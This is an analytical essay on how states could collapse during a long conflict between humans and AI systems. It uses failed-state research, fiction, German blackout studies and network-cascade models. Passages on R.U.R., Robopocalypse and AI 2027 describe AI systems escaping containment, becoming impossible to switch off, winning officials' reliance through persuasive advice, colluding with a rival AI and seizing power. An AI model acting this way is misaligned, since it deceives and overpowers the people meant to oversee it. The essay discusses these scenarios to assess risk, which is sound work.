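# How states and social order could collapse in a long conflict with machines, and what would make the damage last

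## What it means for a state to collapse

A state collapses when its central authority stops working as a state, whether or not the society around it survives. Researchers began studying state collapse in the early 1990s, when central government broke down in Somalia, Liberia and Bosnia within a few years. A machine conflict, meaning a prolonged struggle between human societies and AI systems that act against them, could in principle have the same result. Such a conflict presupposes a loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

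No state has ever fallen to machines, so the evidence on how a long conflict with them would affect governments is indirect. It comes from states that fell apart for ordinary political reasons, from disasters, blackouts and long wars, from officials' crisis exercises, and from fiction about machine uprisings. Most of the terms come from research on failed states.

### Force, services and authority

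The usual starting point is the definition that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its territory. Others, such as nightclub bouncers, may use force only as far as the state allows. A government in exile does not qualify, because it cannot enforce its claim. Legitimacy here means only that the governed believe the state has a right to their obedience. That belief can rest on tradition, devotion to a leader or respect for law.

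Besides belief, Weber wrote, rulers need the material means of force and a staff that carries out orders. He thought the staff ultimately stay loyal because they fear losing their pay and standing. A government could therefore collapse with its buildings and weapons intact if its staff stopped obeying. In short, a state is the organisation that makes binding rules for a territory and can enforce them there.

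Unlike Weber, who refused to define the state by its purposes, the American political scientist Robert Rotberg treats states as suppliers of "political goods", the things that citizens expect from whoever rules them. In *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States*, Rotberg (2003) ranks security first because the other goods become possible only once there is a reasonable amount of it. Security means keeping out invaders, putting down armed threats at home, preventing crime, and giving people a way to settle disputes without weapons. Courts and enforceable contracts come next, then political participation, then schools, clinics, roads, telephones and a working currency. To provide these goods, a state needs capacity, which is the practical ability to tax, police, supply services and carry out decisions.

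Rotberg ranks states by how well they provide security and other public services. Strong states do well on every count. Weak states have a mixed record, and he includes among them basically strong states temporarily weakened by bad management or external attack. A weak state that keeps getting worse is failing. In a failed state, the government faces lasting armed revolt, cannot control its borders and often rules little beyond the capital. He suggests measuring failure by how much of the country the government actually controls, "especially after dark". A collapsed state, which is a rare and extreme case, has no central authority, and people get their security from whoever is strong locally.

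Violence alone does not determine whether a state has failed. Tamil rebels at times held as much as 15 percent of Sri Lanka and in 2001 destroyed its main air force base, yet Rotberg classed the country as weak rather than failed because the government still worked reasonably well for about 80 percent of the population. In *Disorder in the Ranks*, Rotberg (2009) later reduced the test for failure to two conditions: the state delivers very few political goods, and it has lost its monopoly on violence. This brings the test close to Weber's original definition of a state.

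In *Posing the Problem of State Collapse* (1995), William Zartman, who edited an earlier volume on African cases, says a state has collapsed when its structure, authority, law and political order have all fallen apart and somebody has to rebuild them in some form. A coup or a riot does not amount to that. Poor performance doesn't either, so a country could have bad schools for a century without collapsing in this sense. Zartman describes the decline toward collapse as long and without clear thresholds, which is partly why governments notice it late. Collapse also differs from anarchy, because power, though not always legitimacy, passes to local groups, or rivals fight over it. Any body that rules in practice where the state no longer does is a substitute authority.

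Zartman also lists five signs that the end is near:

- The centre fights within itself, and local forces pick up the power that it lets go.
- The government neglects its wider supporters and leans on an inner circle.
- It puts off hard decisions until they pile up.
- It spends its effort on fending off challengers and has no programme beyond that.
- Its own agents start to act on their own account. He thought this probably the most dangerous sign.

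### Five events that people confuse

People often use "collapse" for events of very different sizes. Each of the first four events listed below has happened without the next one following.

| Event | What ends | A case that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | The tenure of the people in office | Britain in 2022, with three prime ministers under one constitution |
| Change of regime | The rules by which people gain and use power | Somalia in 1969, when the army took over a state that went on working |
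| State collapse | Central authority as such | Somalia from 1991 |
| Societal collapse | Social organisation on a large scale, for a long time | The lowland Maya cities, most of which emptied between the eighth and tenth centuries; millions of people speak Mayan languages today |
| Human extinction | The species | None |

A country can lack a regular government for a long time without its state collapsing. After the June 2010 election, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a cabinet, and caretaker ministers and civil servants ran the country in the meantime.

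A change of regime and a state collapse are hard to tell apart up close, since both can begin with soldiers in the presidential palace, but researchers code them separately. Marshall and Cole, in *The Problem of "State Failure" and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach*, describe a data series on political regimes in which an "interregnum" is a complete collapse of central authority, distinct from a slide into autocracy. A change of regime can still lead to state collapse. Zartman found African cases in which the men who overthrew a regime also brought down the state, because they could destroy the old order but had nothing to replace it with.

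Extinction would end every state, but none of the less severe outcomes in the table implies a more severe one. Someone who argues that machines could bring down governments needs further evidence to show that they could end organised society, and more still to show that they could end humanity.

### Somalia from 1991

Somalia is the reference case because its collapse was complete and lasted so long. Menkhaus (2007), in *Governance without Government in Somalia*, calls it the longest-running complete state collapse in postcolonial history. Somalia was not an obvious candidate for collapse because, as Rotberg points out, its people shared a language, a religion and a history of nationalism, though two colonial powers had ruled different parts of the country. *Somalia After State Collapse*, a paper on the economy before and after 1991, gives that divided past more weight, noting that at independence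 the country had different monetary systems and styles of government, and no sense of national identity.

The parts of the Somali state failed at different times. Elected politics ended first, in 1969, when General Mohammed Siad Barre, the commander of the army, seized power, suspended the constitution and banned political parties. Over the next two decades he channelled public resources to his own subclan until the other major clans had turned against him. The state lost legitimacy while its ministries were still in place. Its control over money weakened too. *State Collapse, Informal Networks, and the Dilemma of State Building in Somalia* (Medani 2022) describes private remittance dealers, the hawwalat, who offered better rates and safer delivery than the state's own financial institutions. Barre, deep in debt, devalued the currency to draw foreign exchange into the central bank. When that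 failed, he turned to violence, singling out the Isaaq clan, which had gained most from the remittances. Rotberg dates the failure of the state to the late 1980s, before the civil war destroyed what was left of it.

Somalia's central government collapsed in January 1991. Conditions were then worst where people had the least protection. An account on Hiiraan Online describes militias preying on civilians, mass displacement and a famine. Medani shows that clans fought over remittances and local currencies, the same money that had helped to undermine the old state.

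Much in Somalia kept working without the state, or started again in another form. The Wilson Quarterly's *Where All Politics Is Local*, a summary of research from 1998, describes a country without a state but not in anarchy, where villages, towns and, in Mogadishu, neighbourhoods carried out the basic political functions. Customary law (*xeer*), Islamic courts and other local forums settled disputes. Rotberg noted that private mobile telephone networks had overtaken what was left of the state's landlines. Where formal government existed, municipalities governed best, according to *State Failure, State-Building, and Prospects for a “Functional Failed State” in Somalia*. In the north, Somaliland built its own government.

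*Somalia After State Collapse* finds that Somalia's economy improved relative to other African countries while it had no state, though it warns readers to treat all the data with extreme caution. Stremlau (2019), in *Governance Without Government in the Somali Territories*, calls Barre's state, the one that collapsed, predatory, invasive and strangling for many sectors. Losing a government like that harms people less than losing one that runs hospitals and a power grid, so the finding is probably a poor guide to what a collapse would do to a richer country.

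Central government came back slowly. Conferences in Djibouti in 2000 and in Kenya in 2004 produced transitional governments that had foreign backing but held little territory. The Federal Government of Somalia took over in August 2012, more than twenty-one years after Barre's fall. The United States recognised it in January 2013, but in 2019 Stremlau was still describing its efforts to extend its authority beyond Mogadishu.

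### The quarrel over "failed states"

Somalia is a clear case of state collapse, but researchers and officials have grouped it with many countries whose states did not collapse. According to Marshall and Cole, the phrase "failed state" spread after a 1992 magazine article about a small group of countries whose governments had been overwhelmed by events, and others soon applied it to poor countries in general. In 1994 the United States government set up a State Failure Task Force, with CIA funding, to look for warning signs. Its members first counted only cases in which central authority had collapsed for several years. They found fewer than twenty since 1955, too few for statistical analysis, so they added civil wars, mass killings and turns towards autocracy. *Fixing failed states*, a sceptical essay, puts the expanded list at almost six times the length of the original. Any model that claims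 to predict "state failure" is therefore based mostly on cases other than collapse.

Call (2008), in *The Fallacy of the ‘Failed State’*, concluded that the term "failed state" was no longer useful and that analysts should abandon it. He argued that it groups unlike countries together, which encourages outsiders to prescribe the same remedy for all of them. He also objected that it equates peace with statehood, measures countries against a Western idea of the state, and leaves out the part Western governments played in weakening some of them. Stewart Patrick, another critic whom Marshall and Cole discuss, argued that it makes little sense to group North Korea, which has an effective police state and a huge army, with Liberia, which has struggled to keep order at all.

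In reply Marshall and Cole compare the category to "middle-income country", a label that covers Brazil, India and China without implying that they are otherwise alike. That is fair as far as it goes, but middle-income countries do share an income range. Two countries with the same fragility score may share nothing except the score. (Fragility is a state's vulnerability to losing capacity, legitimacy or control of territory under strain.)

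It is better to keep the scores separate than to add them together. The German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS) rates countries separately on authority (control over violence), capacity and legitimacy. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for authority, 0.9 for capacity and 0.3 for legitimacy, and another scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Both average 0.7, but the first looks like an efficient dictatorship and the second like a decent government losing a war. According to IDOS's *Describing and classifying state fragility*, its researchers convert every indicator to a number between 0 and 1 and use the lowest as the score for that dimension, so clean water cannot make up for a high rate of child deaths. A statistical model then sorts the countries into eight types.

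This mostly addresses the objection that the term lumps different states together, but does less to address the objection that it judges them by a Western standard. The current dataset, *Constellations of State Fragility (3.0)* (2025), measures legitimacy by government censorship, human rights scores and the number of a country's citizens who receive asylum abroad. These are reasonable signs of repression, but they don't measure whether the governed think the state has a right to rule. The dispute matters less for collapse, since Call would keep that term for cases in which the state has collapsed completely.

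### From failed states to machine conflict

In most of the cases these researchers studied, rulers did the damage. Rotberg attributes state failure almost always to human decisions rather than flawed structures, and his main examples are men like Barre and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, who hollowed out institutions for their own gain. In a conflict with machines, the pressure would come from outside the government, which might be doing its best to hold the state together. The closest category on Rotberg's scale, which never included Somalia, is a basically strong state weakened by an external attack.

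The speed of collapse may also differ. In the long decline Zartman describes, a government has years in which it could change course, at least in theory. Syria shows the danger of relying on having that long. IDOS classed it as a low-legitimacy state until 2010, with decent control over violence and some basic services, but as dysfunctional on every dimension from 2012. Marshall and Cole hold that no state is immune and that the probability of failure rises with fragility. However, their evidence comes from political crises and wars between people, and it is unknown whether a strong state would be as well protected against machines. It might have more resources to fall back on, but it would also depend more on the networks that machines could attack.

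The states that recovered also had help from a working state next door or overseas. Rotberg credits Syria with forcing Lebanon's rival leaders to cooperate after the ceasefire of 1990, and Russia with propping up Tajikistan. Sierra Leone needed a West African intervention force, British paratroopers and a large United Nations mission before it improved from collapsed to failed. If machines struck many countries at once, there might be no state left with troops to send.

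## What fiction about machine war and catastrophe says about government

Novelists and playwrights have imagined machines bringing down governments for more than a century. Each plot contains claims about cause and effect, including what fails first, who governs afterwards and whether order returns, though it isn't evidence that events would go that way. Because a writer has to get the characters from each stage to the next, a story can reveal steps that a more abstract argument leaves out. Some of the most useful works are about nuclear war or zombies, because their authors paid closer attention to government than most writers on robots have.

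### Governments that depend on their machines

In Forster's 1909 short story *The Machine Stops*, which has no war, humanity lives underground in single rooms, where one worldwide system, the Machine, supplies air, food, light, music and conversation. A Central Committee governs in name, but it mostly announces changes that nobody decided on. The people who understood the whole system left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a part.

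The trouble starts with small defects. Gasping noises spoil the music, the bathwater stinks and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. Vashti, the main character, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs, and threatens to complain to the Central Committee. She is told that the Central Committee takes complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. People resent each defect for a while and then get used to it. When beds stop appearing all over the world, they suspect sabotage by someone who wants to be king. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. There is talk of a "provisional dictatorship", and somebody asks the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although the station is in France. Then the communication system fails everywhere at once, followed by the light and air.

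In Forster's "The Machine Stops", repair fails first, and then nobody can govern because the committees can act only through the Machine. People also have few fallbacks left. The authorities had earlier abolished the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone objected. In the last hours the door of Vashti's room still opens, because it turns on a plain hinge with no connection to the power station. Her son Kuno believes that people living on the surface will carry on, so order survives only among those who never depended on the system. The story's weakness as a model is that the whole world relies on a single machine, whereas real networks belong to many operators and can fail in part while the rest keeps running.

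In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the English version of the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", Capek (1923) explains how the machines got their weapons, which many later stories skip. His robots are artificial workers, made on one island and sold everywhere. When workmen in America revolt and smash the robots, people give the robots firearms to fight the workmen. Governments then turn robots into soldiers, and many wars follow. By the second act, newspapers report that robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in occupied territory, and that robot infantry has fired on a crowd in Madrid during a rebellion.

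Capek also explains why nobody stops production. Human births have ceased, and the universities petition for limits on production, but the company's shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots to improve their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them too, so each buyer has a reason to go on buying whatever the others do. One of the company's scientists says that nobody has the courage to propose closing the factory, because people would stone that person to death.

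Weber said rulers need weapons and an obedient staff. In *R.U.R.* governments rely on robots as their staff and have armed them, so when the robots disobey, governments have nobody left to send against them. The robots seize firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and no human authority replaces the governments. They spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands, but they face extinction because someone has burned the formula for making them.

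The factory's managers misjudge the revolt twice. They wait anxiously for the mail boat and celebrate when it arrives exactly on time, taking this as proof that human order still holds. The boat carries only leaflets telling robots to kill all humans. Before they learn this, the general manager says he will prevent another revolt by building a factory in every country, each making "National Robots" with their own colour and language, and teaching them to hate one another. Keeping machines under rival controllers might well make a joint revolt harder, but it would leave the original problem in place, since every government would still have an army of robots.

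### Which authority survives

In *Robopocalypse* (2011), by the roboticist and novelist Daniel H. Wilson, an AI called Archos escapes from a laboratory. It has single robots attack people to test how they react, then turns cars, aircraft and lifts on everyone at once. The United States government falls apart. The strongest resistance forms around Gray Horse, in the Osage Nation in Oklahoma, where the tribal government keeps working.

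Wilson explained this choice in an interview that appeared with reviews by Nguyen and Crais (2011). He said that dozens of sovereign Native American governments operate in Oklahoma, with their own police, hospitals, jails and laws. He grew up as part of the Cherokee Nation and always felt that, if the wider world crumbled, "the nucleus of these tribal communities would hold firm". He told The World (2016) much the same, describing small governments that already function fully and would keep going if the larger one failed.

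Wilson expects a government to last if it was complete before the disaster and its people already accepted it. This is more specific than the usual idea that survivors gather around whoever is strongest. Somalia offers some support, since municipalities and customary courts there kept working without a central state. But a hospital also needs electricity and medicine, and Wilson doesn't explain in either interview where these would come from.

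Gray Horse is also remote. In *Fighting the Machines*, an excerpt from Wilson's sequel *Robogenesis* (2014), a soldier recalls that the machines took months and years to cross the Great Plains and climb the town's bluffs. A sovereign government in the middle of a city might not have lasted a day, so readers can't tell from the novels whether Gray Horse survived because of its government or its remoteness.

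*Robogenesis* portrays the new authority less favorably, as a government that saved people and then became dangerous to some of them. An officer in the Gray Horse Army, influenced by a second hostile AI, takes command and starts hunting down people whose bodies the machines altered during the war. Two of the main characters come home, hear of a purge of fighters who aren't Native American, and leave the same night.

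Max Brooks's *World War Z* (2006) is about zombies, but it is probably the best-known fictional account of a state that saves itself by abandoning most of its people. Governments first deny the threat, and then their armies, trained for other kinds of war, lose. They turn to the Redeker plan, named after a fictional South African official who had once planned how the white minority could survive an uprising against apartheid. Under the plan, the army withdraws to an area with natural defences and takes only part of the population. Those people supply labour, and their rescue shows everyone inside that the government still looks after somebody. The army leaves others in isolated groups as bait and resupplies them where it can, so that the zombies stay around them. The United States government holds the country west of the Rocky Mountains and later reconquers the rest, where some abandoned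 communities resist the returning army.

In Max Brooks's *World War Z*, the state gives up legitimacy to keep its capacity to govern. By Rotberg's test of how much territory a government controls, the novel's United States is a failed state for several years. It doesn't collapse, because a central authority still taxes, commands and plans. Its survival plan depends on soldiers obeying an order to leave people behind as bait, possibly including their own relatives. The plan also depends heavily on the enemy being zombies, which are slow, follow the nearest people and can't attack a power grid. A mountain range would give less protection against machines that could fly or reach the safe zone through its own networks, and such machines would have no reason to go after the people left as bait.

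### Losses that last for generations

In these two novels the war ends and something like the old society comes back. The BBC film *Threads* (1984), written by Barry Hines, follows the city of Sheffield through a nuclear attack and the thirteen years after it. City officials follow their emergency plan and go to a bunker under the town hall, but the attack buries the entrance. They try for a while to direct food and rescue work by radio, with little effect, and die underground before anyone digs them out. Continuity of government, the set of plans meant to keep lawful authority working when leaders, buildings or communications are lost, fails here because the officials survive the attack but can't reach the people they are supposed to govern.

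Elsewhere in the film, the surviving authorities control people by giving food to those who work, and soldiers shoot looters. A crude order returns, but a decade later the survivors farm by hand, and children born after the war barely speak in sentences. Hines places the lasting damage in these children, who never learned what their parents' generation lost.

In Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959), mobs respond to a nuclear war by killing scientists and other educated people, whom they blame for the weapons, and burning their books. A monastic order in the American desert saves what papers it can. For centuries the monks copy documents they don't understand, and one of them spends years on a decorated copy of an electrical blueprint. More than a thousand years after the war, a scholar can make sense of the texts again, just as a nearby ruler is building an empire by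 conquest. Six centuries later, advanced states exist again and fight another nuclear war.

Miller and Forster both describe people who have complete instructions but can't use them. Miller adds that survivors may destroy knowledge on purpose. After a war with machines, computer engineers would be an obvious target for survivors' anger, even though the country would need them for repairs. The novel is not evidence that such attacks are likely, but a recovery plan that relies on experts coming forward assumes they would be safe.

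| Work | What fails first | Who governs next | How order returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Machine Stops* | The repair system | Nobody | Only among people already living outside |
| *R.U.R.* | Control over robot soldiers | The robots | Not for humans |
| *Robopocalypse* and *Robogenesis* | Everyday machines, then national government | The Osage Nation and scattered resistance groups | Groups regain contact and win, but a second war follows |
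| *World War Z* | Official honesty, then the army | A smaller version of the old state | Reconquest |
| *Threads* | Contact between officials and the public | Regional authorities that control food | Partly, at a much lower level |
| *A Canticle for Leibowitz* | Cities, then learning | Local rulers, with the Church keeping the records | After many centuries, followed by another war |

### Stories that governments and analysts have used

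Fiction can make the effects of a catastrophe more concrete, and officials have sometimes commissioned it for that reason. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the United States Congress on scientific questions, published *The Effects of Nuclear War*. Two of the study's main findings were that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after the war ended, and that the effects nobody could calculate in advance mattered at least as much as the ones analysts tried to measure. To help convey the effects it couldn't calculate, the office commissioned a short story from a journalist, *'Charlottesville'* (Randall, 1979), and printed it as an appendix. According to a news item from the American Institute of Physics, the aim was to give a more concrete understanding of what survivors would face.

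In *Charlottesville*, a story reprinted by the National Park Service, an attack kills nearly 100 million Americans, but no bomb falls on the small Virginia city. Within a week, refugees push the population of the city and the surrounding county from under 90,000 to 150,000, and there is food for about three weeks.

In Randall's account, local government becomes stronger. For the first week, officials and police forces cooperate. Then the city council and the county board meet in the courthouse basement and agree on an emergency government under the city manager, who takes control of all resources "for the duration of the emergency". The county sheriff takes charge of public safety. Everyone avoids the words "martial law", although Randall describes the result as almost totalitarian. Existing bodies set up this emergency government through existing procedures, which supports Wilson's idea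 about what lasts.

The city's problems are practical. In the third week it issues identity cards and gives out flour, powdered milk and lard only to people who have them. A card can take three days or more to process. Some refugees steal cards, and a printer is selling forgeries within two days. Nobody knows how much fuel the area holds, because earlier surveys recorded only the tanks' capacity. Above all, the city can't make clothes, medicines or spare parts. Although the story is about the survival of government, its outcome depends on supplies that no local government controls. Randall suggests that the complexity of American society might itself stop any one part of it from rebuilding.

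The story became a key source for *The Day After*, the American television film about nuclear war, and so reached far more people than the study's tables could have. This is also a reason for caution, because viewers took away one writer's version of events that the office itself had called incalculable.

P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote their novel *Burn-In* (2020) with a similar purpose and footnoted the sources for its technology. Knake's review for the Council on Foreign Relations, *With "Burn-In," Cole and Singer Show Us the Robotic Future We Need to Avoid*, describes a near future in which robots and AI have taken almost all jobs, including those of corporate lawyers. Washington has burned-out buildings and homeless camps, and people who can afford it have moved to guarded compounds. An FBI agent hunts a terrorist while training a robot partner, and the country then suffers devastating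 failures in the systems it depends on. Knake found hardly any coherent response to unemployment in the book beyond jobs that one restaurant creates out of charity, and the president only vaguely promises a basic income.

In *Burn-In*, the government has lost much of the public's confidence before anyone attacks the infrastructure, and a human being is behind the attack. The book's footnotes let a reader check whether a given device exists or is in development, and Knake says that he used the references in *Ghost Fleet*, an earlier novel by the same authors, as starting points for his own research. But a reader can't use the footnotes to check whether mass unemployment would lead to the society in the book. A footnoted plot can look better supported than it is, because the authors invented the connections between the parts that the sources cover.

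Novelists have also worked for governments more directly. Wilson told Scientific American that he had done some threat forecasting for the United States government.

### Curtis on the social contract

In *Postapocalyptic Fiction and the Social Contract* (2010), the political theorist Claire Curtis reads postapocalyptic novels as versions of the "state of nature". Philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes and John Locke imagined this condition without government to ask why people would agree to be governed. In the novels, a catastrophe removes the state. The survivors learn what life is like without it, then work out terms for living together.

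The terms of the social contract depend on what the writer thinks people are like. Hobbes expected a war of all against all without a government, so in his account people accept a ruler with almost unlimited power out of fear. Locke thought people could recognise each other's rights without a government and needed one chiefly to settle disputes, so his government is limited. Curtis finds these positions, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, in novels such as *Lucifer's Hammer*, about a comet strike, and *Alas, Babylon*, about a Florida town after a nuclear war. Half of her book is about Octavia Butler's *Parable* novels, where she sees a new kind of contract based on people's vulnerability and dependence on one another.

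Her reading explains why the plots resemble each other, but it also limits what we can conclude from them. Hobbes and Locke asked what could justify a government, not how people behave after a collapse. A novel that follows this pattern shows which government its author thinks survivors would have reason to accept, which might be very different from the one they would get.

Writers who begin with a state of nature, where there are only individuals and families, in effect assume that every authority between the household and the national state has disappeared, including councils, churches, police forces and tribal nations. Research on collapsed states suggests that these authorities often survive. Randall and Wilson keep them, which makes their accounts of the first months more believable than a story in which strangers meet on an empty road.

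### What a story cannot show

A story can show that an argument is missing a step, as *R.U.R.* does for any argument that goes straight from clever machines to armed ones, but it cannot show how likely the outcome is. Detail makes the likelihood harder to judge, because each added event makes a scenario less probable but often makes it seem more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability of a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a higher figure, although a break must be at least as probable as an invasion followed by a break.

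In the 2011 interview printed with Nguyen and Crais, Wilson gave his professional opinion that robots would not rise up and slaughter humankind. He thought the idea of an uprising stood for our fear of depending almost totally on technology to survive. He was speaking long before today's AI systems existed, so his remarks are weak evidence about them. They do suggest that his novels are a better guide to dependence on technology than to the motives of machines.

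Plots are also biased toward a few people who make a difference, because readers want to follow them. In a review for Strange Horizons, Phoebe North complained that the same small cast keeps turning up in *Robopocalypse*, often with family ties that the story doesn't need, so that the war seems to involve "only a tiny handful of soldiers". A story like that gives little space to the tax offices, water companies and grain shipments that a failing or recovering state would depend on.

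Kara.Reviews' *Review of Robopocalypse*, a reader's blog post, identifies two more distortions in the novel. The narrator chose and edited the records that make up the book, and he announces at the start that they show people pulling together in desperate situations, so the book isn't evidence that the public would behave that way. The reviewer also objects that the novel uses the fall of the American government to represent the fall of government everywhere. Apart from the United States, Wilson focuses mainly on Britain and Japan, which are also rich and rely heavily on technology. Places with fewer machines to turn against people might fare quite differently.

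After the first day in *Robopocalypse*, nobody doubts who is attacking, and the enemy has a location in Alaska and an antenna that someone can destroy. A real government might not know for weeks whether it faced a machine, a foreign army or an accident. It might also have no single target if copies of the system were running in many countries. Some writers, such as Forster and Capek, let humanity lose, but a war that readers follow for hundreds of pages usually has to be one people can win.

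### When a war with machines would be long

Most of these plots depend on a long war, which requires an unusual balance of strength. Hobbes based his argument on rough equality between people. He thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help, so everyone had a reason to make peace. Humans and machines may not be equal in this way, and either side could be much stronger.

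One possibility is that the machines are much stronger than people. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews calls this the great weakness of robot apocalypse stories, since a sufficiently powerful AI could put itself in a bunker and use existing nuclear weapons on everyone else. It could also wait. Wilson avoids this problem by making Archos want to protect the rest of life on Earth, so it rejects weapons that would destroy other life too and kills people more slowly.

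If the machines are much weaker, the war never starts. *Robopocalypse* includes this case too, before the main story begins. As Nguyen and Crais recount, the scientist who made Archos had woken it thirteen times in a protected laboratory. Each time it told him it meant to destroy mankind, and he shut it down. The war happens because he makes a mistake on the fourteenth attempt. This kind of containment can work many times and still fail because of one mistake.

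A war would last, then, only if three conditions held at once. First, people would have to be unable to switch the machines off, perhaps because copies were running in too many places, or because the same computers also ran hospitals, payments and power stations that people couldn't do without. Second, the machines would have to be unable or unwilling to finish the war quickly, perhaps because they had few robots and no factories of their own, or needed human labour to keep the electricity on. Capek's robots order their followers to spare factories, railways and mines because they want to go on working, and an enemy that wants to keep such things can't simply bomb a country flat. Third, people would have to keep enough food, weapons and communications out of the enemy's reach to go on fighting.

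A long war also requires that balance to last, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Human armies adapt over months and years, while software can be copied in minutes, and a system that improved its own weapons or reasoning could turn a stalemate into a defeat before the other side noticed. Wilson's soldiers keep up for a time by taking apart captured machines and reusing the pieces, but the enemy still brings out something new almost daily. People might also gain the advantage, for example by finding a weakness that all the copies shared. Since either side could break the stalemate, a short war that somebody wins seems more likely than a struggle of many years. That limits the use of evidence from failed states and long wars between people, which mostly applies to years of stalemate.

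*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, shows a takeover without that stage. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up its AI research, and one of these systems turns out to be pursuing its own goals. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and returns to a system whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, although a small group of them holds much of the power.

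In the other ending, the company and the government carry on because they fear falling behind China. The next system is helpful and persuasive, and officials come to rely on its advice. They let it direct the building of robot factories and weapons, which they believe they need against China. The American and Chinese systems then negotiate a peace treaty that people welcome, and together design a successor that serves the systems' own goals. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone within hours, using biological weapons.

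No government collapses along the way in *AI 2027*. This reverses the usual order, in which states fall first and anything worse comes later. It is still a story, with the same limits as other fiction. *AI 2027* comes with separate forecasts for some of its inputs, such as computing power and the speed of AI research, which critics can test one by one. The chain of decisions by presidents and company boards is harder to check.

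If such a chain did occur, the usual signs of fragility would give no warning. Rotberg's measures would show a strong state almost to the last day, with secure borders, working services and a growing economy. Its capacity would rise because machines were doing more of the work. Each improvement would also leave officials less able to refuse the machines' advice.

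## How power, communications, payments and records fail

The systems a country runs on can mostly break one at a time, unlike the single Machine in Forster's story, but they depend on one another. Water pumps, telephone exchanges and cash machines need electricity, and the power grid needs communications to control it. A breakdown in one system can therefore disable others, which is called a cascading failure. A government can lose much of its capacity this way even if all its ministers remain in office.

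### What stops when the electricity does

*What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011) traces, sector by sector, the effects of a power failure lasting at least two weeks across several German federal states. The German parliament's technology assessment office produced the study at the request of a parliamentary committee. Nothing on that scale had happened in Germany, so the study is a scenario built from literature and experts' estimates. The longest outage it cites, in the Münsterland region in 2005, lasted up to seven days and affected 250,000 people.

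In a power cut, telephones are the first to fail. Landline handsets lose power at once, and the local exchanges fail next. Mobile phones stay charged for a few days, but their base stations are soon overloaded or out of power. Radio lasts longer, because public broadcasters can keep transmitting and millions of people own battery sets. The authorities can therefore still make announcements well after people have lost the means to tell them what they need.

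Germany would have plenty of fuel in a blackout, but distributing it would be hard. The law requires large reserves, mostly in above-ground tanks from which tanker lorries can fill up by gravity. Most petrol stations would close, however, because their pumps are electric. Hospitals, waterworks and control centres would all be running on diesel generators, so their seemingly separate backups would depend on the same fuel deliveries. Without a telephone, somebody would have to work out which of them was about to run out and get a lorry there through blocked roads.

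Water supply also depends on pumps. Without them, water reaches only the places that gravity can supply. Toilets block, disease becomes more likely, and fire brigades have less water just when people are cooking and lighting their homes with open flames. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells for drinking water, though Petermann and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough for long.

Payments fail unevenly. Banks can keep settling with one another throughout a blackout, using generators or offices outside the affected area. Their customers can't reach them because card terminals, cash machines and online banking have stopped, so people with money in the bank may be unable to buy food.

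| System | Backup | Roughly how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile networks | Batteries and generators | Minutes before overload; hours to a few days of reserve power |
| Police and fire service radio | Batteries at relay stations | 4 to 8 hours on the old analogue network, 2 hours on its digital replacement |
| Federal government networks | Generators | 2 to 3 days |
| Water and sewage | Stored water, generators | A few hours in most places |
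| Private road traffic | Fuel already in the tank | About a day |
| Food shops | Stock on shelves and in warehouses | A few days |
| Hospitals | Generators, stored medicines | Reduced service, close to collapse within a week |
| Cash for the public | Bank branches that stay open | A few days |
| Payments between banks | Generators, sites elsewhere | The full two weeks |

Germany manages disasters through crisis staffs at local, state and federal level, which can act together only if they have the same information about what is happening. Petermann and colleagues conclude that they wouldn't have it. The law adds to the confusion, since the rules for the health sector alone are spread over at least eleven statutes and ten sets of regulations. Petermann and colleagues write that even with every available force mobilised, the state "can no longer meet its duty of protection" in the affected area.

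That is a loss of capacity in one region. The study's summary also states that preventing a collapse of society as a whole would be almost impossible, which is a stronger claim than the analysis supports. The study follows supplies for two weeks and, by its own account, has little research to draw on about how people would behave. It also assumes that the country outside the blackout still works, with grain reserves, an army and banks. It is most useful as a timetable of failures, though the timings are dated because they are based on the networks of 2011.

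According to Euronews (2025), a German government risk analysis from January 2025 called the country's grid one of the safest and most stable in the world. But Petermann and colleagues argue that a reliable supply makes people and firms less prepared, so the rare failure does more harm.

### Why two linked networks can break suddenly

The German timetable suggests a gradual decline, as batteries run down one after another. Physicists have found that networks that depend on each other can also fail all at once. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), the preprint of a paper published in *Nature* in 2010, sets out the standard model.

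One model has two networks of equal size, one of power stations and one of the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with its own computer, and neither works without the other. The nodes within each network are linked at random, with an average of k links each. A node works only while it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network and its partner belongs to the main connected cluster of the other.

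If some power stations are destroyed at random, leaving a share p, some of the survivors lose their links to the main cluster and stop working, and their partner computers stop too. This breaks up the computer network in different places from the power network, because its links run differently. More computers are cut off, their partner power stations fail, and the damage passes back and forth between the two networks until it stops spreading or nothing is left.

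A short equation gives the result. Let P be the share of nodes still working at the end. A node has probability p of surviving the first damage. The chance that none of its links leads to the working cluster is e^(−kP), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−kP). The node needs such a link in both networks, which is why the term is squared:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network the equation is the same without the square.

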